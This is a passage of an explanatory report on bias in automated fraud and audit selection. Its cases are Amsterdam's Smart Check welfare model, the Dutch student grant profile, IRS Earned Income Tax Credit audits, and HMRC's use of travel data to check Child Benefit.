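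Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. The city had trained the model on 12,707 people it had already investigated. Only 52 of them were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, yet being young raised the score more than anything else. Rotterdam never ran the code it had written to check whether some groups were overrepresented among the high scores, but it ran similar checks, found bias it could not remove, and suspended the model in 2021. Braun and colleagues had no figures on what investigators found in each group, so they could not tell whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often.

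### Smart Check and its fifteen inputs

In Amsterdam, a caseworker normally reads each new welfare application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a learned model that would take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

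The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns the effect of each input separately and adds the effects up, so that people can see what contributed to a score. Its 15 inputs included earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality, age and postcodes, the last being a possible proxy for ethnicity. It dropped age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients. The council still wanted the experiment stopped. In March 2022 it wrote that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

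An application that scored above 0.56 went to human review. According to the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, one enforcement officer checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department made the decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too readily.

The model was trained on 3,400 earlier investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label depended partly on the judgement of whoever applied it.

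### Four ways to count a wrong flag

The model had no data on nationality, but it still treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
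| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those the model flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fare worse on the fourth because flags against them were more often mistaken. The results can differ in this way because the groups had different base rates. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch cases and 47% of Dutch cases were labelled "investigation-worthy". When base rates differ, making an imperfect model fairer on one measure generally makes it less fair on another. It is impossible to tell from the table whether non-Dutch applicants made more errors or staff had been quicker to apply the label to them.

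Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is defensible, but the measure understates the gap for people who had done nothing wrong. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged on the city's measure, but 70% more likely when only applicants who needed no investigation are counted.

The city also tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

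Amsterdam then measured its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do. They erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. So the model, which did not have nationality as an input, was more biased against foreigners than the staff it was supposed to replace.

### Reweighting the training data

Over the past decade, researchers have developed many statistical methods for measuring and reducing such differences, and Dutch public bodies have written accompanying guides, as TU Eindhoven's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) recounts. Amsterdam published a Fairness Handbook in 2022. For Smart Check, the city used reweighting, which makes some training examples count for more than others.

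In an invented example, a city has old files on 1,000 Western and 1,000 non-Western applicants, and 400 of the Western files and 600 of the non-Western files are labelled investigation-worthy. The city weights the files so that the weighted share with that label is the same in both groups.

| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | 400 files × 1.25 = 500 | 600 files × 0.83 = 500 |
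| Not investigation-worthy | 600 files × 0.83 = 500 | 400 files × 1.25 = 500 |

In the weighted data, half of each group is labelled as worth investigating. Nationality therefore no longer predicts the label, and proxies for nationality improve the model's predictions much less. Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions.

The city needed to know each person's nationality to reweight the data, even though the model never received it as an input. A stricter rule banning nationality from the whole project would have prevented this correction. Reweighting also treats the entire difference between the groups as something to remove. If non-Western applicants do make more mistakes, perhaps because the forms are harder for them, the model will learn to underestimate how often they make them.

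In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the correction for nationality widened that gap. The city did not notice because it had not tested for parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model can look fair to migrants as a whole and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

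### The live pilot

In mid-2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences for applicants. The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. It was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

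Published accounts disagree about whether the model and caseworkers were compared on the same applications. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer make that comparison. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model did no better than caseworkers is based on their performance in an earlier period, with different applicants.

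The city had trained the model on files of which more than half were investigation-worthy, so a cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the excess of flags. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would easily have solved this. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Weights that balanced the old investigations may not have suited the new applicants, and some of the difference may be chance, since splitting 1,600 applications by nationality and outcome leaves fairly small groups.

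Before the pilot, the city said in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than staff did. Both claims came from tests on older applications, and neither proved true when the model was used. The entry now lists the model as out of use but still contains the claims.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a system with such bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. Some of the team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city put its costs at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

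### Three neutral facts about a student

DUO's system contained no learned model. Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant, and some claim it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a hand-written profile to choose which students to check for this. Municipalities and local fraud investigators helped design the profile in a pilot, according to the minister's answers to the Tweede Kamer (2023).

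The profile gave each student between 0 and 180 points based on type of education, age, and the distance between the student's address and the parents' address. Vocational students scored higher than university students, younger students higher than older ones, and students registered near their parents higher than those registered far away. An official then went down the list for each region and chose whom to check, usually with a home visit.

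Each factor looks reasonable, and distance has an obvious link to the suspected abuse, but groups differ in how far from home they study. In an invented example with two groups of students, 4% of each group misuse the grant, whether or not they live near their parents. The agency visits one in ten of the students who live near their parents and none of the others.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
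| Students | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Live near their parents | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Visited | 400 | 100 |
| Misuse found | 16 | 4 |
| Visited although they did nothing wrong | 384 | 96 |

Group A gets four times as many visits and accounts for 80% of the misuse found, so anyone who looks only at the results will think that its students cheat more. If living near home is correlated with misuse, the visits will find more of it. But an honest student in group A will still be roughly four times as likely to be visited as one in group B.

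### What the national statistics showed

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study DUO commissioned from the Dutch non-profit, traced this effect through the real system. Of the 248,650 students who received the grant on 1 February 2014, 22% had a non-European migration background, meaning they or a parent were born outside Europe. They made up 36% of the students the profile rated high-risk and 63.2% of the 2,810 officials picked for a check. They were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high-risk, 6.2 times as likely to be picked, and 3.0 times as likely to get a home visit that found no misuse.

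Education level and distance from the parents' home accounted for most of this. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of those in the lowest levels of vocational education but only 13.2% of those at research universities. Their share was above 40% among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% among those living more than 50 kilometres away. Students with a non-European background also tended to be older, which lowered their scores, but not by enough to offset the effects of education and distance.

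Human review made the disparity larger. Among students whom the profile had already rated high-risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be picked as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced and pointed to their instructions as a possible cause. The instructions excluded student houses from home visits and drew attention to students registered with relatives or close to their parents. Distance therefore counted in both the risk score and the official's choice. Algorithm Audit's earlier main report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), found that students registered at zero distance from their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit.

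The 2019 data also suggest that the officials' selection contributed to the disparity. By then the grant went mostly to vocational students, and those with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as others to get a high-risk rating. This was partly because DUO often had no address for the parents of students who had migrated themselves, and it put these students in a separate "unknown" category. Officials still picked students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as those of Dutch origin.

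### Did the profile work?

DUO had a serious argument for its method, which found misuse at roughly ten times the base rate. In random samples, 3.6% of students were misusing the grant in 2014 and 3.8% in 2017. DUO's normal process found misuse in 38.9% of its checks in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019. Few learned models in this field, and certainly not Rotterdam's, are known to improve on random selection by as much.

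However, those percentages reflect both the profile and the officials' choices, so they do not show that all three factors were useful. The random samples contained 387 and 293 students, with only about 14 and 11 cases of misuse. Algorithm Audit found consistent support in these samples for some distance categories, but not for age or type of education. The government accepted this in its answers to the Tweede Kamer (2024) and conceded that type of education had not been a justified criterion. DUO could have dropped that factor, one of the two main sources of the disparity, without losing one it could show was useful.

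The audit attributes the large number of findings against students with a non-European background mostly to excessive checking. But excessive checking does not explain why visits to these students more often ended in a finding. The 2014 counts imply that about 60% of visits to them found misuse, against about 16% of visits to everyone else. This gap could come from a real difference in misuse, a difference in how officials chose the students, or a difference in how inspectors judged what they saw. Algorithm Audit could not separate these explanations because the random samples were too small and it had no way to study the home visits themselves.

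### Getting hold of the excluded data

DUO's criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court rulings. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned the agency about bias in them. In 2019, after the scale of the childcare scandal became clear, DUO checked whether its profile discriminated directly. It found that the profile used no protected characteristic, but it apparently did not look into indirect effects. The check gave false assurance, because a profile that leaves out ethnicity can still select some ethnic groups more often than others.

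The first strong evidence came from outside, in 2023, when lawyers told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had defended in such cases had a migration background. Members of the Tweede Kamer (2023) then asked the minister whether it wasn't naive to claim that ethnicity played no role because the algorithm did not contain it. The lawyers' numbers were alarming but not conclusive, since students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of the students checked.

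A proper test compares how often each group is selected, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. DUO did not have this information, and it could not simply start asking students because European privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. The consultancy PwC used migration statistics by postcode instead, but could not establish with certainty whether DUO had treated equal cases equally. Any agency that does not record a characteristic faces this difficulty, as the American tax authority does with race.

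DUO sent the students' data to Statistics Netherlands, which linked it to population records and returned only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, for 1,401 groups such as "high-risk and picked for a check". Neither DUO nor the auditors learned any individual student's origin. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that public bodies can sometimes get such totals, but private companies cannot request them. They add that the EU's AI Act allows the use of sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but that it remains unclear how this fits with privacy law.

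Amsterdam, by contrast, could compare results by nationality, sex and age itself, and it had used nationality to reweight the training data. But the law prevented it from giving applicants' records to journalists. Lighthouse Reports therefore wrote its own tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals for eight characteristics. The journalists discovered the bias against parents this way. They had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, though the journalists saw no sign of manipulation.

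The choice of characteristic used to test or correct for bias also matters. Amsterdam's correction used nationality. At DUO, the most overrepresented students were the Dutch-born children of non-European migrants, who made up 12.5% of recipients but 32.5% of the highest risk category. Many of them are presumably Dutch citizens, so a test by nationality would have missed much of the problem.

Holstege and colleagues tried to avoid using sensitive data altogether. Their program repeatedly splits people into clusters and looks for clusters that the profile rates high-risk unusually often. In DUO's data, the worst-affected cluster contained many vocational students and many who lived near their parents. This finding is useful for prompting further questions, but it partly restates the profile, which gave points for both traits. The researchers still needed the national statistics to confirm that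 the cluster contained many students with a non-European background. They present the method as a starting point for human judgement.

### The cost of finding out late

The government apologised in March 2024. The Dutch data protection authority later concluded that DUO had no objective justification for its criteria, that the profile had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background, and that processing their data was therefore unlawful, Computable reported. On 29 October 2024, a court ruled in one student's case that the discriminatory selection made the evidence against the student unlawful and unusable, according to the education ministry's letter to parliament, *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*.

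The ministry decided to reverse DUO's decisions in all such cases so that students would not each have to go to court. It set aside €61 million for more than 10,000 people who had been fined or made to repay grants, according to LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*. In a letter published by the upper house, the education minister acknowledged that people who had deliberately misused the grant would also get money, which the Ministerie van OCW called socially undesirable. Because the selection was flawed, the ministry reversed even decisions that were correct on the facts. Testing the selection in 2012 could have spared honest students unnecessary visits and allowed DUO to uphold its well-founded decisions.

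### The case for a profile people can read

People can at least find and correct flaws in a profile they can inspect, and the DUO case partly supports this. Once the auditors had the statistics, they could trace the disparity to education and distance, see that age reduced it, and test each factor against the random samples. Rotterdam's model combined 500 decision trees, in which the same fact could raise one person's score and lower another's, so nobody could have separated the effects of its factors as clearly. Openness also helped in Amsterdam, where the city gave outsiders several versions of its model and stopped the pilot within months of starting it.

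But DUO's three criteria had been open for anyone to read for more than ten years before the bias came to light. You can learn which facts count by reading a rule, but finding out whom it affects requires data on the people selected. Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024) therefore calls for strict regulation of risk profiling in general, which would cover simple profiles as well as learned models.

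Human judgement is harder to inspect than a rule or a learned model. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own measurements, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that this also meant choosing a biased process. The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

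## United States tax audits: selection that does not use race

The United States pays one of its largest benefits, the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), through the tax system. It goes to low-paid workers, mainly those with children, and reaches about 31 million households a year. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects no data on race and does not use it to choose which claims to audit. Yet Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The Dutch student grant profile also left out origin and still selected unevenly. The US researchers, who included IRS and Treasury staff, could also test what would happen if the agency looked for a different kind of error.

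### How the Dependent Database picks returns

The credit is refundable, so the IRS pays out any amount above the tax a person owes. In 2014, the main year of the study, it was worth up to $496 for a worker without children and $6,143 for one with three or more. A child counts only if they are related to the claimant in one of several listed ways and lived with the claimant for more than half the year. An unmarried partner's child does not count, even if the claimant helps to support the child. By the usual estimates, around a quarter of the money is paid improperly.

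About three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited in 2014 came from the Dependent Database, a hand-coded system with a learned model inside it. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes how the system works.

1. Coded rules compare each return with other records and flag possible errors. The records include a federal registry of child custody and support orders, and Kidlink, a Social Security file that links children to their birth parents.
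2. A learned model scores the flagged returns. The model used from 2009 to 2024 had found patterns in old audits that tended to precede a change to the return, and gave each pattern a confidence value.
3. The system ranks the scored returns and selects from the top until it fills the planned workload.

No official reviews a return before this selection. The IRS then usually writes to the taxpayer, withholds the credit and asks for proof. Claimants who do not reply will normally lose the credit. Between 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of the audits that the database selected ended without a reply from the taxpayer.

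The coded rules check claims against other records, but those records are incomplete or unreliable. Kidlink covers only parents, although grandparents and aunts can also claim the credit. In 2011 the IRS judged the custody registry too unreliable to justify freezing refunds without an ordinary audit. It still uses the registry to choose whom to audit, so an unreliable record can lead to an audit letter, and a taxpayer who doesn't answer the letter can lose the credit.

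GAO also found a flaw in the scoring. The final score depended on the number of patterns in a return and their total confidence. If the model averaged the confidence values, as this suggests, adding a pattern at 0.5 to a return with one at 0.9 would lower its score from 0.9 to 0.7, even though the return would show more signs of error. Some risk scores in the database also varied by sex, and nobody had updated them since 2001.

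### Estimating race without recording it

Elzayn and colleagues had 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, but no record of anyone's race. They estimated the probability that each filer was Black from the person's first name, surname and census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people:

P(Black | names, area) ∝ P(Black) × P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(area | Black).

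They calculated the same product for non-Black people and scaled the two results to add up to one.

The researchers used two methods to turn these probabilities into audit rates, and the two err in opposite directions. In an invented example, 1,000 filers each have an 80% probability of being Black, and another 1,000 each have a 20% probability. The agency audits 20 people in the first group and 8 in the second.

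The first method weights each filer by the probability. It gives an audit rate for Black filers of

(0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 8) / (800 + 200) = 1.76%

and a rate for other filers of 1.04%, a gap of 0.72 percentage points. This is too low if the agency audits Black filers more often than others with the same estimated probability.

The second method draws a straight line through the two groups' audit rates, 2.0% and 0.8%, and extends it to probabilities of 0 and 1 that a filer is Black. This gives estimated audit rates of 2.4% for Black filers and 0.4% for others, a gap of 2 percentage points. The estimated gap is too high if people with certain names or in certain neighbourhoods are audited more often for reasons other than race, such as poverty.

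The researchers checked whether the errors ran in these directions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include race. The errors did run in these directions, both for taxpayers overall and for EITC claimants, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates, which were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points for all taxpayers. Among EITC claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates* reported that Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims for the credit and received 43% of the audits concerning it.

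The method's formula assumes that first names, surnames and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which the researchers concede is probably false. They lacked a first name, surname or neighbourhood for 27% of returns, and matched only 47% of the North Carolina records. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) applies another method to IRS data on mortgage interest deductions, and notes that methodological problems had left the size of the racial gap in those deductions unclear.

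Elzayn and colleagues got similar results when they used neighbourhood alone, left out incomplete records or checked their assumptions against voter data from six other states. A separate study of tenants in certain subsidised flats found a gap in audit rates too. The estimation method is therefore unlikely to have created the whole difference, although the exact ratio remains uncertain.

### Random audits as a benchmark

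Ordinary audits reveal errors only on the returns the IRS selected, so they cannot show what another selection method would have found. The researchers therefore used 71,878 research audits from 2010 to 2014, for which the IRS draws returns at random from different groups of taxpayers and examines them almost line by line. They treated the EITC claims among these as a small population with known errors and tested different selection rules on it.

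The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants with similar amounts of unpaid tax. Black claimants tended to have more unpaid tax, but that explains at most part of their higher audit rate.

### Why the target changes who is picked

An agency that audits the people most likely to have made an error of any size will not pick the same people as one that tries to find the most unpaid tax. Two invented tax returns show why.

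| | Return A: wages and two children | Return B: a small business and one child |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 60% | 40% |
| Excess credit if there is an error | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Other unpaid tax if there is an error | $0 | $15,000 |
| Expected excess credit | $3,000 | $1,200 |
| Expected total unpaid tax | $3,000 | $7,200 |

An agency with time for only one audit picks A if it is looking for any error, and B if it is looking for the most unpaid tax. It also picks A if it counts only excess credits, because it then ignores most of what B, the business owner, might owe.

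Elzayn and colleagues found that the decisive choice for the racial gap was which errors to count, rather than whether to rank returns by the chance of an error or its size in dollars. When they ranked returns by the chance of an error above $100, Black claimants' relative audit rate rose if the model predicted all unpaid tax but fell if it predicted only excess credits. Public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who do not qualify for refundable credits, so it uses the narrower target of excess credits.

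The researchers trained models on the random audits to predict either excess credits or total unpaid tax. The models had largely the same information as the IRS, without race, sex, age or location. Each simulation selected 1.45% of EITC returns, the share the IRS had audited. To separate the effect of the choice of target from the effect of wrong predictions, the researchers also ranked returns by their actual errors, which an agency cannot know in advance.

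| How returns were selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average unpaid tax per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the IRS, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | not simulated |
| Predicted excess credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Actual excess credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

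The model that looked for excess credits came close to the IRS's own results. Looking for all unpaid tax reversed the gap.

This is because the two targets lead to audits of returns with different mistakes. Of the returns with the largest excess credits, 80% wrongly claimed a child, while 86% of those with the most unpaid tax understated business income. The random audits found wrongly claimed children on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The researchers suggest that lower marriage rates among Black Americans contribute to this gap, because the rules don't let people claim an unmarried partner's child. Non-Black claimants were more likely to have understated business income by very large amounts, and some of them appeared poor enough for the credit only because of this.

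None of these selections used race, so in this case the choice of target mattered far more than the ban on using race. The ban prevents the IRS from treating two identical returns differently because of race, but such treatment did not cause the gap. A new target would not make audit rates equal either. If the IRS selected by predicted unpaid tax, it would audit other claimants nearly four times as often as Black claimants. That gap would be easier to justify because it would broadly follow the amounts owed, although the predictions exaggerate the difference in those amounts.

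### Missing fathers and other prediction errors

An agency could look only for excess credits and still produce a smaller gap than the IRS does. Selecting by actual excess credits gives a gap of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for predicted excess credits and 2.0 for the IRS's selection.

Missing data probably explains some of the racial gap in audit rates. The birth records that the IRS uses did not identify the father for 53.6% of the children on Black taxpayers' returns, compared with 36.9% for other taxpayers. The records are therefore less likely to confirm a Black father's valid claim. The gap was especially large, in percentage points, among unmarried men claiming children.

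Rules about a model's inputs can help with this problem. When the researchers removed six inputs that differed markedly by race from their model of excess credits, it performed about as well and the racial gap was substantially smaller. They caution that their model only approximates the confidential IRS one, so removing the same inputs there might not have the same effect. Still, the test suggests that a rule about proxies can narrow a racial gap that remains when only race itself is banned.

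### Cheap audits by post

Targeting excess credits suits an agency with few experienced auditors. An EITC audit cost the IRS about $370 if the return showed substantial business income, and about $23 otherwise. In the simulations, targeting total unpaid tax instead raised the share of these more expensive audits from 3% to 93%. The average audit would therefore cost about $345 instead of $33, but would find about $4,200 more unpaid tax.

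Each audit selected by predicted total unpaid tax would still be well worth its cost, but with a fixed budget the IRS could carry out only about a tenth as many. At the simulated averages, one such audit finds about $10,000, while ten audits selected by predicted excess credits find nearly $60,000. The most promising business returns would bring in more than the $10,000 average, but the IRS still has a financial reason to choose postal audits.

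Postal audits can also look more successful than they are. The IRS judged the database mainly by its no-change rate, the share of audits that leave a return as filed. If a claimant did not reply and lost the credit, the IRS counted this as a change, like a proven error. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. GAO warned that planning based on these results could steer audits towards people who do not answer letters. IRS officials replied that earlier research had not found large numbers of eligible people among those who did not reply, and that the resulting overestimate of errors was similar for Black taxpayers and others.

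The attention to credits also has political causes. In 1997 House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to preserve the EITC in exchange for stricter enforcement. But Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize excess credits over other unpaid tax. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) shows the effect on poor taxpayers in its analysis of audits for 2014. Audit rates peaked at about 1.2% among people with very low incomes, and excluding audits specifically about EITC eligibility reduced this to about 0.7%.

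### The agency's reply and its new models

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency did not and would not consider race when choosing whom to audit. He stressed the "substantial uncertainty" in any estimate by race, but accepted that Black taxpayers might face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. By September the IRS (2023) had confirmed the study's general findings in its own research. It promised far fewer audits by mail of refundable credits and had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children lived.

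The IRS also blamed dishonest tax preparers. In the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), Black taxpayers made up an estimated 20% of EITC claimants and 26% of those who used high-risk preparers, a difference much too small to explain a threefold gap. Elzayn and colleagues also found that the gap remained after they adjusted for how people prepared their returns.

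In 2024 the IRS replaced the database's scoring model with a newer learned model but kept the coded rules. GAO reported that the new model had a lower no-change rate in its pilot but also selected many people who did not respond or could not supply enough proof. These cases may explain part of the lower rate, along with better detection of errors.

The IRS also planned two pilots, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). One would replace the coded rules with a learned model that looks for all kinds of EITC errors. The other, which began in August 2024, uses a learned model to select business expenses for audit by mail. It tests whether the IRS can pursue a broader target without the expense of in-person audits. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal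 for reducing the racial gap and had no results from the pilots yet.

### The position in 2026

The IRS has since lost much of the capacity it would need to pursue a broader target. In fiscal 2025 its workforce shrank by thousands, including auditors, and its audits brought in $3.5 billion less, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. GAO reported in 2026 that by March 2025 the IRS had disbanded the office leading its modernisation and was deciding which of the projects to continue. The future of the pilots is therefore in doubt, because the money for such models came from the modernisation programme.

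Pressure to audit the credits has grown. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* that the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. In September 2026, audits still fell overwhelmingly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers, according to Hood (2026) in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*.

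## British benefits: a travel-data check and a model for Universal Credit

In 2025 Britain's tax department, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used flight records to look for parents who had moved abroad while still receiving Child Benefit. The check used a fixed rule to match two sets of records, with no learned model. HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 families and later accepted that about 14,400 of them were entitled to the money. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a learned model to pick out risky requests for advances of Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, and is testing another model. A family can lose money or time before anyone decides whether it is entitled to a benefit, although both departments stress that staff make the decisions.

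### From a missing flight to a 12-week absence

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the United Kingdom, but after the first award HMRC may not hear from a family again until the child turns 16, so it relies on parents to report a move abroad. HMRC originally estimated that it lost £10 million to £30 million a year to people who had left, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

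The Home Office holds passenger details that airlines submit before departure. Under the matching rule, it compared these with HMRC's list of claimants and returned the names of people who appeared to have been abroad for 12 weeks or longer.

The rule works only if the data show both the outward and return journeys. Suppose a mother in Belfast flies to Spain for a week, returns through Dublin airport and drives home across the land border. The data contain her flight out but no flight back, so after 12 weeks she looks like an emigrant. The same could happen to someone who came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, because HMRC at first used only flight data. Some people had not travelled, because they had cancelled at the last minute, after the airline had sent their details.

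Better records were not available because Britain does not collect border control data when people leave, and the Home Office systems used for data sharing did not hold the data collected when they arrive. The Home Office told HMRC that the travel records could not establish residence on their own and were only a starting point for enquiries.

### The payroll check in the pilot

HMRC ran a pilot on a random sample of 200,000 claimants from March to December 2024. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as a claimant's death or a government posting abroad. Experienced staff then looked up the others in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, and removed 527 who seemed to have kept a job in Britain during or after the supposed absence.

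This cross-check did not help the self-employed, who are not in PAYE, and it took some skill. Staff had to decide, for instance, whether a company director's salary or an occupational pension was any evidence of where the person lived.

HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claims and found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. That is a good result, but the 61% probably includes some eligible people, because HMRC also ended payments to those who never replied.

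HMRC changed three things before it expanded the programme in August 2025.

- It moved the payroll check from the start of the enquiry to the end. The experienced staff it had planned to use were delayed, and it thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.
- It sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (EEA) a 14-page form with 73 questions, because some of them might still be entitled under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. The pilot form had 14 questions.
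- The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made it more likely that HMRC would question parents about an absence from before their child was born.

Staff agreed the first two changes at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment. A cross-government board then approved wider use of the data based on the pilot's results. The board oversaw data sharing but not HMRC's enquiries, and HMRC did not tell it about the changes. Its approval therefore gave false assurance, because the pilot had included the upfront payroll check.

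### Suspension before evidence

HMRC suspended payment as soon as it opened an enquiry. It then gave the parent a month to send return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a summary from the family doctor. The family had to prove that it lived in Britain because of one weak sign that it had left. Someone who had cancelled a trip had no return ticket to send. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so an eight-week suspension would leave it about £360 short until HMRC paid the arrears.

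In its equality assessment, HMRC had expected a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible claimants, who would make up less than 1% of all recipients. It considered this better than asking every family to reconfirm its entitlement periodically. The argument is reasonable as far as paperwork goes, but it leaves out the loss of the payments.

HMRC told the auditors that it had not automated any of these decisions. Staff followed guidance to suspend each claim by hand, and other staff later read the evidence and decided on eligibility. HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in the busiest week. Without the payroll check, the staff who suspended claims had little more to go on than the travel match and, like Robodebt's staff, could not correct it.

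### How many of the families were eligible

The National Audit Office compared the pilot and the first rollout as they stood in April 2026.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

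In the pilot, the 527 people cleared by the payroll check kept their benefit throughout. In the rollout, HMRC had already suspended benefit for the 5,327 people when it brought back a simpler version of the check in late October.

Other published totals differ. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, from a news site that helped to expose the problem, put the number of wrongly suspended families at more than 17,000, before HMRC corrected its data. The National Audit Office's press release, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, gives "over 8000", which seems to leave out the families cleared by the payroll check. Marks (2026), a letter to MPs from HMRC's chief executive, gives the latest count. By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 families as eligible and 9,300 (39%)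 as ineligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 families (90%) were eligible.

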